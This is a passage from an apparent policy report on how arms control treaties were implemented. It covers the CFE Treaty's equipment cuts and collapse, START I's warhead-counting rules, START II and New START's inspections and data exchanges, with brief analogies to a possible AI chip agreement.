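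The transfers were legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet, and the Soviet foreign minister had described them in a letter to Washington five weeks before the signing. Moscow was also withdrawing its troops from Eastern Europe and had to put their equipment somewhere. But the transfers had a large effect on the cuts the treaty required. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the cuts proposed when talks began would have removed about 60 percent of the Warsaw Pact's weapons in Europe, twice the share that the Eastern group finally had to remove.

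The size of the change shocked many delegates when they compared declarations in Vienna. American officials first told President George Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 items were unaccounted for. By January 1991 US intelligence had lowered its estimate to 2,000 or 3,000, and this part of the dispute faded.

A second Soviet manoeuvre caused more trouble. The high command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry, set up new coastal defence forces with 813 tanks, and assigned 1,701 troop carriers to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate nuclear missiles. Moscow argued that the treaty did not cover naval units and that the rocket forces' vehicles were for internal security. This left almost 5,500 items west of the Urals but out of the count. The other 21 states rejected the argument. The treaty counted all such equipment in the area except for listed exemptions, which did not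 include naval units.

According to FAS, the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The deadlock lasted until a Soviet general brought a compromise to Washington in May 1991, and on 14 June the Soviet Union made two pledges.

The first, the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), was legally binding. The naval and coastal units could keep their 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, but the Soviet Union had to make equal cuts elsewhere in its forces. Half of the extra tank cuts, rounded up to 467, had to take place west of the Urals. The rocket forces' troop carriers stayed outside the count but could not exceed 1,701. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of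 the Statements* explains that this arrangement settled the numbers without either side giving up its reading of the counting rule.

The second pledge was only politically binding. Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of the number it had moved. It also promised not to store the rest in complete sets for military units, since storing them that way would have made them easier to bring back. Western inspectors had no right to visit these areas, so the Soviet Union had to leave evidence that satellites could see.

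Russia, which inherited the second pledge, missed the deadline. The Jamestown Foundation reported that by late 1995 Russia had eliminated 1,141 tanks, 608 armoured vehicles and 2,709 artillery pieces. That was less than a third of the pledged total. The Russian general in charge said that weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless. In May 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. They also agreed that Russia could, under certain conditions, leave vehicles outdoors with their hatches open until they decayed.

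This episode happened because the treaty's boundary ran through the territory of its largest party and everyone knew well in advance that the count would take place at signature. The percentage schedule did not cause it. An AI agreement with gaps in its coverage would create the same temptation to move chips. The INF Treaty avoided the problem between its two parties by covering their missiles worldwide.

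### Eight states inherit one liability

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before the CFE Treaty took effect. Eight of its successor states became parties, which, with the division of Czechoslovakia, brought the number of parties to 30. In May 1992 the eight met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet equipment and ceilings among themselves. The other parties then went ahead with the treaty on the understanding that the eight states' reduction obligations would add up to the Soviet Union's original obligation.

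In December 1992 the new states declared liabilities that were 1,789 tanks short of the original Soviet figure of 7,575 and 819 armoured vehicles short of 9,890, though they included 401 more aircraft than the Soviet figure. Fighting in the Caucasus and Moldova had destroyed some vehicles and left others with forces that no government controlled. Departing Russian troops had also left behind scrap that nobody wanted to own. Armenia and Azerbaijan declared no liability, although both reported more equipment than the Tashkent agreement allowed them. By November 1994 the gap for tanks had fallen to 539, but the gap for armoured vehicles had grown to 1,394.

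The cause was political, but the percentage method made the problem worse. Interim targets such as 60 percent were calculated from the excess each state declared, so they required no cuts for the missing tanks, which no state had declared. The other parties could also check each state's holdings against its national maximum levels. By that measure, Azerbaijan was over its limits at month 40, regardless of the liability it had declared.

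### How to destroy a tank

A weapon stopped counting toward its owner's limit only after the owner had carried out an approved procedure and notified the other parties. FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* sets out the procedures in detail. To sever a tank, workers removed the turret, disabled the breech and cut the gun barrel no more than 100 millimetres from the breech. They also cut through one of the pivots that held the gun, cut two pieces from the edge of the turret opening and removed the parts of the hull around the drive on both sides. The owner could keep the radio and other parts. A state could also blow a tank up, crush it or drop a wrecking ball on it until the hull cracked in three places.

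States could convert some tanks into bulldozers, cranes or fire engines instead of destroying them, but only up to 5.7 percent of their national maximum or 150 tanks, whichever was greater, and never more than 750. Smaller allowances covered museum pieces and practice targets. A state could also count equipment lost in accidents toward its cuts, up to 1.5 percent of its national maximum, if it reported each accident within a week.

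Equipment destroyed in combat did not count toward the required cuts, although Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, asked for credit for it. Inspectors could not have checked such claims in a war zone, and a state could have reported a hidden tank as a lost one.

Exports were a bigger gap because the treaty did not count equipment awaiting export. In *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, Wallner (1997) reports that several states used this exception to lower the number of weapons they had to cut. Wallner considers selling surplus weapons to other regions consistent with the treaty but morally questionable.

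NATO met part of its liability by moving weapons within the alliance, which was called *cascading*. A state could give tanks to an ally that was below its national maximum, or to one that agreed to destroy more of its own older equipment in return. The United States, with a liability of 1,898 tanks, gave 1,994 to its allies, including 932 to Turkey, and had another 639 old M-47s destroyed. In total, NATO members transferred 4,206 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). These transfers let the alliance scrap some of its oldest weapons and modernise its poorer armies. FAS's *Residual Levels* shows that Greece ended the reduction period with 599 more items than it started with. The treaty allowed this because it limited totals and did not prohibit modernisation.

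### What the cuts cost and achieved

*Conventional Arms Control* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that the treaty would cost the United States more than $134 million in its first three years. Germany spent over 100 million marks. The poorer states found it harder to pay. Belarus put the cost of removing its 3,758 items at $33 million, or about $8,800 each, while its economy was collapsing.

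The parties responded by making destruction cheaper. In April 1993 Russia invited observers to a base near Saint Petersburg and showed that disabling a tank's drive on one side worked as well as disabling it on both. The treaty's joint commission in Vienna approved this change, and later approved a German crushing machine and a Polish wrecking-ball method for artillery. The commission could approve such changes without amending the treaty.

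This was not enough for Belarus. In February 1995 its president, Alexander Lukashenko, stopped all destruction and called the expense "economically unjust", according to FAS's *Cost of TLE Reductions*. Work resumed that autumn after promises of Western aid, too late to meet the November deadline. The delay was a direct result of the schedule, which gave every state 40 months regardless of wealth, and the treaty had no fund to help those that could not pay.

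Until then the reductions had run ahead of schedule, with more than 70 percent completed by the end of the second phase, when the treaty required 60 percent. By 17 November 1995 the parties had removed 50,170 items, more than the original liabilities combined, according to FAS's *The CFE Treaty*. Wallner gives a lower figure of 47,424, or 95 percent of what the treaty required. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Belarus, Ukraine and Russia all missed their own targets, but both groups of states were below every ceiling. NATO was far below, with 14,156 tanks, partly because the United States had withdrawn forces from Europe for its own reasons. Inspectors had made more than 2,500 visits, and fewer than 50 had led to disputes.

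### The flank dispute and the end of the treaty

The treaty set tighter limits for the northern and southern edges of Europe, called the *flanks*, to stop either side from massing forces there. The Soviet Union accepted these limits in 1990, when nobody expected it to break up so soon. After the breakup, Russia could keep only 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles in active units across its two flank districts, which covered more than half of its European territory. One of these districts was the North Caucasus, where war broke out in Chechnya in December 1994.

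Russia had been asking for changes since 1993, and in November 1995 it openly exceeded the flank limits. The compromise of May 1996 made the flank zone smaller and gave Russia three more years to comply. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996) reports that Russia could keep 4,397 armoured vehicles in the zone until 1999, about what it already had there. The limit then fell to 3,700. The parties had rewritten the rule to fit Russia's existing forces because they preferred weakening the limit to letting Russia remain in violation of the treaty.

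The two groups were also becoming meaningless, because the treaty defined them by Cold War alliances. Poland still counted towards the Eastern ceiling after it joined NATO in 1999. That year the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group ceilings with limits for each country and its territory. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia replied that the two matters were unrelated, and in July 2007 it announced that it would suspend the original treaty. That December it stopped sending detailed data and accepting inspectors.

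Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* traces the collapse to the failure to agree on Russia's place in European security. The record supports this, because the reduction period had ended twelve years before the suspension and neither side was complaining about how it had worked. Still, a treaty with fixed groups and zones was poorly suited to countries that changed alliances or ceased to exist.

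In 2011 the NATO members stopped carrying out their obligations to Russia, though they kept applying the treaty among themselves and with its other parties. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, citing NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the adapted treaty. NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary. Poland suspended it at once, the United States in December and Germany in April 2024.

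Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reported that European diplomats said in November 2026 that their countries were ready to discuss reviving ways to prevent military conflict with Russia. But in Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026), published on 5 December, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna ruled out talks on conventional weapons unless they dealt with what Moscow sees as the root causes of the security crisis.

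## START I: three interim ceilings and warheads counted by type

START I covered the long-range missiles and bombers with which the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, weapons that the INF Treaty had left out. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991, nine years after talks began. Sokov, in *START I Treaty*, calls it probably the longest treaty in history. Much of its length comes from the problem of counting warheads that neither side could see from outside.

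### Equal ceilings at three dates

The American and Soviet strategic forces were nearly the same size in September 1990, the date of the baseline declaration. The table compares the Article II limits, from the State Department's *START Treaty*, with the baseline figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an official American commentary. The mobile-missile figures come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. A delivery vehicle is a deployed missile with its launcher, or a heavy bomber. The months run from the treaty's entry into force.

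| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Month 36 | Month 60 | Month 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Attributed warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Of these, on missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
| Throw-weight (tonnes) | 2,361 | 6,626 | – | – | 3,600 |
| Heavy missiles | 0 | 308 | – | – | 154 |
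| Warheads on mobile land missiles | 0 | 618 | – | – | 1,100 |

Common ceilings suited two forces of similar size. By month 36 the United States had to remove 1,413 attributed warheads and the Soviet Union 1,121, so neither could sit idle as Belmar did. The required pace then rose; the United States had to remove an average of about 470 warheads a year in the first phase, 600 in the second and 975 in the third. In Lockwood and Thomas's model the steps get smaller as disarmament nears completion, but START I stopped far short of that point. The slow start probably helped both militaries to plan.

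The separate ceiling on missile warheads mainly affected the Soviet Union, which had 92 percent of its attributed warheads on missiles, compared with 78 percent for the United States. A long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, while a bomber takes many hours, so missiles are better suited to a surprise attack. *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and its verification* describes the sublimits and counting rules as ways to reduce the weapons most capable of a first strike.

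The limits on throw-weight, heavy missiles and mobile missiles had no interim stage. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its target, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. Only the Soviet Union was above the throw-weight limit, and neither side was above the limit on mobile missiles.

The only heavy missiles in service were the Soviet SS-18s, which carried ten warheads each. Without an interim limit on them, the Soviet Union could have met the ceilings at months 36 and 60 by scrapping older missiles while keeping all 308 SS-18s until the final phase. The INF negotiators had used the ratio rule to guard against the same tactic. For START I, the Soviet Union promised in a side letter to remove at least 22 SS-18s and their launchers every year, which over seven years comes to 154, or half the force. The letter is reproduced in the Federation of American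 Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991).

The promise set an annual minimum. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation*, if Moscow destroyed 30 launchers in the first year, it still had to destroy at least 22 in the second. It also had to destroy the silos rather than convert them, because it could later have turned converted silos back into SS-18 silos. The promise was legally binding, but the negotiators kept it out of the treaty itself in deference to Soviet domestic politics.

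### From launchers to warheads

In START I, a "warhead" is a unit used for counting. The treaty calls the physical object a reentry vehicle, the cone that protects a nuclear bomb as it falls through the atmosphere. Counting the warheads on a party's missiles took two steps.

First, the party counted its deployed launchers: silos, mobile launchers and submarine tubes. Each launcher counted as holding one missile, even if the missile was away for repair, so the party could not lower its total by claiming that some silos were empty.

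It then multiplied the number of launchers for each missile type by the number of warheads that the baseline declaration gave for that type. The 500 American Minuteman IIIs, at three warheads each, counted as 1,500, and the 308 Soviet SS-18s, at ten each, counted as 3,080. The two governments had agreed on almost all of the per-missile numbers in December 1987, at the summit where they signed the INF Treaty.

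The number was usually the most warheads that anyone had seen the type carry in a test. Congressional Research Service (1982) traces this principle to SALT II, an earlier treaty that never took effect. The Soviet Union had tested three types of missile both with a single warhead and with several. American negotiators argued that nobody could tell which version was in a closed silo, and Moscow eventually agreed to count every missile of those types at the maximum.

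START I prohibited parties from testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to it, and from ever raising that number. No missile could carry more than ten warheads. The treaty count for missiles was therefore the legal maximum, and the actual load could be lower.

### New missiles and the 40 percent rule

The declaration gave no number for a missile developed after 1991, so the missile was counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner had tested it. The drafters anticipated that a party might test a missile that made ten release manoeuvres but released only three warheads, so they counted every release manoeuvre as a warhead.

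A party could also simply hold back in tests. It might build a missile able to carry eight warheads, test it with two, and add the other six in a crisis. The treaty therefore set a floor based on the missile's size:

minimum attributed warheads = (0.4 × throw-weight) ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

The American commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, and dividing that by 100 gives 4.4, so the missile counts as at least four warheads even if it was tested with only two.

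The 40 percent figure was a compromise. In modern missiles, about half the throw-weight goes to reentry vehicles and the rest to fuel, guidance and the release mechanism. Soviet negotiators said that some of their designs were less efficient and insisted on 40 percent, so that the formula would never assign a missile more warheads than it could carry. A missile that devoted half its throw-weight to reentry vehicles could therefore carry more warheads than the formula's minimum. In the example, such a missile would have room for five.

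The 40 percent rule also had an exception for missiles with several warheads and a front section of a "fundamentally new design". The treaty's joint commission had to decide whether the rule applied to them, and until it did, only the tested number of warheads counted. Each party could have no more than two such types.

### Bombers counted at a discount

A heavy bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many of them it carried. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on this at Reykjavik in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*. Each American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, and each Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16.

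The discount applied to the first 150 such American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Each bomber beyond that counted at the maximum number of cruise missiles its model was equipped to carry. The American baseline listed 189 B-52s with cruise missiles. The first 150 counted as 1,500 warheads and the other 39, at 12 each, as 468, for a total of 1,968.

The discount could leave up to 1,500 American weapons and 1,440 Soviet ones uncounted. But the United States benefited more, because in 1990 the Soviet Union had only 99 bombers with cruise missiles, which allowed it at most 792 uncounted weapons. The United States also had 385 other heavy bombers that counted as one warhead each, while the Soviet Union had 63. The cut-off at 150 was a concession to Soviet complaints that the rule undercounted American weapons.

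### Lowering a missile's number

Counting every missile at its type's maximum penalised a party that kept its missiles but put fewer warheads on them. The treaty therefore let each side lower the number of warheads attributed to existing missile types. These reductions, which became known as *downloading*, could total no more than 1,250 warheads at any one time.

Removing warheads from a missile was also an easy way to cheat, since an owner could keep the spare warheads in a bunker and put them back. The Soviet Union wanted to cut its rail-mobile SS-24 from ten warheads to five while keeping the extra warheads, according to an account in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. The final text limited the reduction to four warheads per missile, so it would not have allowed that.

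Other conditions made the removal of warheads harder to reverse or hide. Each side could remove warheads from one named missile and two other types, and those two types could account for no more than 500 of the 1,250 warheads allowed. The heavy SS-18 was excluded. All missiles of one type at a land base had to carry the same number of warheads, so that inspectors would know what to expect. If a party took more than two warheads off a missile, or any off a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one.

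This last condition was weaker than it sounds because the treaty did not define a platform or provide a way to verify that a party had destroyed one.

The named Soviet missile was the SS-N-18, which submarines carried. In 1987 the two governments had agreed to count it as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 Moscow announced that it had cut every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the old warhead platforms. The Americans accepted the new count but counted the four warheads removed from each missile against the Soviet allowance. With 224 missiles deployed, this used 896 of the 1,250 warheads allowed.

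### A force that counts for less than it can carry

A hypothetical American force shows how far the treaty's warhead count could fall below the number a force could carry. The B-52H and B-2 capacities are Congressional Budget Office estimates cited by the Los Alamos Study Group.

| | Number | Warheads counted for each | Treaty count | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trident submarine missiles | 400 | 8 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
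| Minuteman IIIs, lowered from three to one | 500 | 1 | 500 | 1,500 |
| B-52Hs with cruise missiles | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B-2s with bombs | 20 | 1 | 20 | 320 |
| Total | 1,020 | | 4,720 | 7,020 |

The treaty count omits a third of this force's capacity. The treaty would allow the 1,300 uncounted bomber weapons but not the 1,000 uncounted Minuteman warheads, and restoring those warheads would mean refitting 500 missiles.

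Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996) estimated that the United States could deploy up to 9,000 weapons under the 6,000 ceiling, but Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* says that the rules "slightly undercount" the warheads deployed. These statements are compatible because the magazine described what the rules would permit, while Bleek described what the two countries actually had.

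Like Arden and Belmar, both governments accepted the gap because they could count missiles and bombers from outside, but not the warheads inside them. A satellite can photograph silos, submarines in port and rows of aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that both countries got most of their information from their own satellites and sensors, and used data exchanges and inspections to confirm it.

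The fixed numbers also made inspections simpler. A team could pick a missile at short notice and check that it held no more than its attributed number, without working out how many warheads the whole force carried. The same check would not have worked for bombers. Air forces normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so there is nothing on the aircraft to count (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule*, 2010). New START later dropped the fixed numbers for missiles and counted the warheads actually loaded.

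### When a new weapon starts to count

START I did not ban production as the INF Treaty had. Both sides could modernise and replace their forces, so the treaty had to say when a new weapon came under its limits:

| New item | Moment at which it comes under the limits |
|---|---|
| Missile | It first leaves the factory |
| Mobile launcher | It first leaves the factory |
| Silo | Workers finish the digging and the concrete, or 12 months after digging begins, if that is earlier |
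| Submarine launch tubes | The submarine is launched |
| Heavy bomber | The airframe first leaves the assembly building |

At each of these moments, something large is in the open, where the other side might see it. The 12-month rule for silos stopped a party from keeping one out of the count by never finishing it.

A new silo or submarine tube counted immediately as if it held a missile. But a missile still in development had no attributed number of warheads, because its type was untested. According to the American commentary, the owner would have to declare an existing type of missile in the launcher and convert it later.

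A newly built missile was classed as non-deployed and did not count toward the 6,000-warhead limit until it had a launcher. It had to be either at a declared site or in transit, which could last no more than 30 days. The treaty limited non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers to 250 but set no overall limit on spare missiles for silos and submarines. Silos and submarine tubes are hard to hide, and a spare missile is not much use without one. Mobile launchers are easier to hide, so the Americans kept their inspectors at the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory, where they had been since the INF Treaty.

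### Seven years of cuts

The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the signing, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four became parties in May 1992, and all but Russia promised to give up their nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament argued over the terms for more than two years. The treaty took effect on 5 December 1994, nearly three and a half years after it was signed. Such a delay would matter more in a treaty limiting AI chips than it did for missiles.

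The table lists attributed warheads from data the parties exchanged. The figures for 1994 and December 2001 come from the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001), which projects the former Soviet states' final total. The figures for 1997 and 1999 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *START Treaty* (1997) and *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1999).

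| | United States | Former Soviet states | Next ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 | |
| December 1994 | 8,824 | 9,568 | 9,150 in December 1997 |
| July 1997 | 7,957 | 7,946 | 9,150 in December 1997 |
| January 1999 | 7,958 | 7,362 | 7,950 in December 1999 |
| July 2001 | 7,013 | 5,988 | 6,000 in December 2001 |
| December 2001 | 5,949 | 5,520 | |

The ceilings were based on the size of the forces declared in 1990, but the deadlines ran from 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* records that both sides had begun scrapping weapons before the treaty took effect. By the day it did, each side already had fewer than 2,100 delivery vehicles, and the United States was below all three ceilings for month 36, so the first phase required no further American cuts. The former Soviet states still had to remove 418 warheads to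 meet the ceiling on all warheads, and 588 missile warheads to meet the ceiling on those.

In March 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin said in the White House's *Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reductions in Nuclear Forces* (1997) that the treaty was "ahead of schedule". That July the former Soviet states were just below the total warhead ceiling for December 1999, and the United States was seven warheads above it. The American total then stayed the same for at least 18 months.

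In July 2001, five months before the deadline for the final phase, the United States was still 1,013 warheads over the limit. By December it had removed 1,064 warheads from the count but only 61 delivery vehicles. No vehicle in service counted for more than ten warheads, so scrapping 61 could remove about 610 at most. Most of the rest probably came from lowering the number of warheads attributed to vehicles that stayed in service.

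These totals also lagged behind the actual removal of missiles. A silo counted until its owner had destroyed or converted it, even if the missile was gone. The United States had removed its Minuteman II missiles near Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri by May 1995, but did not destroy the last of the 150 silos until December 1997.

Ukraine was the extreme case. It had sent all its nuclear warheads to Russia by 1996, but the July 1997 data listed it with 1,196 because it still had the missiles and bombers that the treaty counted as carrying them. The count overstated how many weapons were ready for use, but it gave Ukraine a reason to finish destroying the launchers. In July 2001 it still had 13 SS-24 silos, which counted as 130 warheads.

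All the parties were within the limits by the deadline. Sokov counts 335 American and 243 Russian inspections over the seven years. According to the Acronym Institute (2002), Russia's foreign ministry said in December 2001 that it still had questions about how some obligations had been met but expected to settle them soon.

The number of missiles and bombers ready to deliver warheads fell, but the treaty did not require anyone to destroy the warheads themselves. Bleek cites estimates that by the end of 2001 the United States had more than 5,000 warheads in reserve and Russia had more than 13,000 in its stockpile, including shorter-range weapons.

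### START II: two phases that never began

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, almost two years before START I took effect. It too had phases, with each side cutting to between 3,800 and 4,250 warheads within seven years of START I's entry into force, and to between 3,000 and 3,500 by 1 January 2003. Under the main sublimits, listed in a Federation of American Scientists table (1996), land-based missiles with several warheads could carry up to 1,200 warheads in total after the first phase and none after the second. The limits for heavy missiles were 650 and then zero. START II also ended the bomber discount and counted the weapons each bomber was equipped to carry.

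The ban on land-based missiles with several warheads was much harder on Russia. In 1990, 64 percent of the Soviet Union's attributed warheads were on land-based missiles, compared with 23 percent of the United States'. To match the Americans under START II, Russia would have had to build several hundred new single-warhead missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START II*. Russian opponents also complained of "reducing without destroying", because the United States could meet its limits by taking warheads off its submarine missiles and could later put them back.

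START I's deadlines all ran from its entry into force, so slow ratification delayed the whole schedule without shortening it. START II's final deadline was a calendar date, so delays left less time to meet it. By 1997 the Russian parliament had not approved START II, and Russia was short of money to destroy its missiles. The two governments agreed to move the deadlines to the end of 2004 and the end of 2007. To make up for the delay, they promised to deactivate the missiles by the end of 2003, by removing their warheads or by another agreed method. Like the INF Treaty's "corral", this would have reduced the threat well before the missiles were all destroyed.

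The postponement then needed approval. The Russian parliament accepted START II in April 2000 on condition that the United States ratify the new deadlines and a set of 1997 agreements on missile defence. The United States never ratified either. On 13 June 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. Russia declared START II void the next day, two and a half years before the first of the postponed deadlines.

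## New START: one deadline and no interim ceilings

On 24 May 2002, three weeks before Russia declared START II void, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, a much looser agreement. It gave each country until the end of 2012 to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. It had no interim ceilings and did not define a deployed warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), the United States counted the weapons stored near its bombers, while Russia counted no bomber weapons. Each side had to report its total only once, on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to end.

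New START replaced the Moscow Treaty before that day came. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. New START brought back START I's definitions, data exchanges and inspections but kept the Moscow Treaty's single deadline.

### Three limits

Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (U.S. Department of State, 2010) set three limits that both sides had to meet by 5 February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force. The table compares these limits with the forces each side declared in February 2011.

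| | Limit | United States, 2011 | Cut needed | Russia, 2011 | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 882 | 182 | 521 | 0 |
| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 250 | 1,537 | 0 |
| All launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 324 | 865 | 65 |

An empty silo, or a submarine in overhaul, counted towards the limit of 800 but not the limit of 700. The gap between the two limits left room for repairs. The limit of 800 also stopped a party from keeping hundreds of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. START I had capped spare missiles for mobile launchers, but New START set no limit on spare missiles of any kind.

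New START also dropped START I's separate limits on heavy missiles, mobile missiles and throw-weight, and Article II gave each party the right to decide the make-up of its own forces.

### Counting the warheads on board

In place of START I's attributed warheads, New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, and that number could differ between missiles of the same type and change over time. Each bomber counted as one warhead, an arbitrary number, because its weapons were normally in storage. The three treaties would have counted the same weapons very differently:

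| | START I | Moscow Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident missile loaded with four warheads | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Trident submarine rebuilt to carry only conventional cruise missiles | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| American bomber with 16 nuclear bombs stored at its base | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Russian bomber with 16 nuclear bombs stored at its base | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The United States had four of the rebuilt submarines, so START I counted 768 warheads that were not there.

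Inspectors checked the new count by sampling missiles rather than opening every one. Up to ten times a year, they could visit a missile, submarine or bomber base at short notice. The hosts first told them how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened it. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

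A small sample was useful because the hosts had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before they knew which one the inspectors would pick. Suppose a country secretly put an extra warhead on one missile in ten. A single random check would have a 10 percent chance of finding one. Ten checks, a year's worth, would have a 65 percent chance, and thirty would have a 96 percent chance. If only one missile in a hundred had an extra warhead, a year of checks would probably find none, but a force of 400 missiles would then have only four extra warheads.

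The new rule also made reductions easier to reverse, because New START dropped START I's cap on downloading, the removal of warheads from missiles. The American force planned in 2014 had 400 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and 240 Tridents with a total of 1,090. START I originally counted three warheads for each Minuteman III and eight for each Trident, so the same missiles would have counted as 3,120 warheads instead of 1,490. The United States could keep the removed warheads in storage.

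### A serial number for every missile

The two sides exchanged full data 45 days after the treaty took effect and updated it every six months. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, usually the serial number from the factory. Under START I, the parties had recorded these numbers only for mobile missiles. The database listed the items at each site, and each party had to notify the other when it moved one. Inspectors could compare the numbers on the missiles they found with those in the database.

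A single missile in the wrong place was evidence of a violation, as it was under the INF Treaty's location rules. To hide missiles, a party would have had to keep them away from every declared site for as long as the treaty lasted. AI chips could carry serial numbers, as the missiles did.

Identifiers and notifications also replaced the American inspectors at the gates of the Votkinsk factory. Russia now had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. By late November 2019 the two countries had exchanged 19,128 notifications, about six a day.

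The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year: ten at operational bases and eight at places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. START I had allowed 28, but a New START visit to a base combined two kinds of START I inspection, so the Congressional Research Service considers the quotas roughly equal. Both countries used their full quota every year up to 2018, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The treaty let them publish overall totals but kept coordinates and identifiers secret, which addressed some of the military objections to openness.

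### Why there were no interim ceilings

New START probably lacked interim ceilings largely because of where the two countries started. Russia was already below two of the three limits and had to remove only 65 launchers or bombers to meet the third. The United States had to cut its warheads by 14 percent, compared with 43 percent under START I. Common interim ceilings would have required cuts almost entirely from the United States.

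Both governments also wanted to decide for themselves how to reach the limits. The plan the Obama administration sent to the Senate in 2010 allowed for up to 720 deployed missiles and bombers, 20 more than the treaty would permit. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators that with seven years to go he saw no need to settle the final force yet, and the Pentagon did not publish its final force plan until April 2014. Russia was replacing much of its arsenal and could not be sure when its new missiles and submarines would be ready.

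Fear of cheating had faded too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built dozens of long-range missiles a year, but by 2010 Russia was adding fewer than ten. The Americans also had a good idea of what Russia owned from fifteen years of START I data.

The data each side declared shows how they used this freedom:

| | US warheads | US deployed | US total launchers and bombers | Russian warheads | Russian deployed | Russian total launchers and bombers |
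|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,124 | 1,537 | 521 | 865 |
| April 2014 | 1,585 | 778 | 952 | 1,512 | 498 | 906 |
| September 2014 | 1,642 | 794 | 912 | 1,643 | 528 | 911 |
| September 2016 | 1,367 | 681 | 848 | 1,796 | 508 | 847 |
| March 2017 | 1,411 | 673 | 820 | 1,765 | 523 | 816 |
| February 2018 | 1,350 | 652 | 800 | 1,444 | 527 | 779 |
| Limit | 1,550 | 700 | 800 | 1,550 | 700 | 800 |

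Russia's warhead count rose by 17 percent in the first five and a half years of New START. In September 2016, 17 months before the deadline, it was 246 above the treaty's limit. Russia was putting new missiles with several warheads into service faster than it retired old ones. Some American analysts thought it was preparing to leave the treaty, while others pointed out that no limit applied yet. Russia then retired many of its older missiles and was 106 warheads below the limit at the deadline.

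An interim ceiling of, say, 1,650 warheads after five years would have settled that argument sooner. Russia declared 1,735 in March 2016, so it would have had to retire old missiles earlier or openly break the treaty. The single deadline worked, but the cuts were small and neither side seems to have wanted to cheat. A party that did want to cheat could have built up legally for almost seven years before missing a target.

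The American numbers fell faster but not steadily. When a submarine went in for work on its launch tubes, its warheads left the count until it returned to sea. Some of the American launcher cuts were only on paper. They included 100 silos that had stood empty for years but still counted under START I because the Air Force had never destroyed them.

### Does a disabled launcher still exist?

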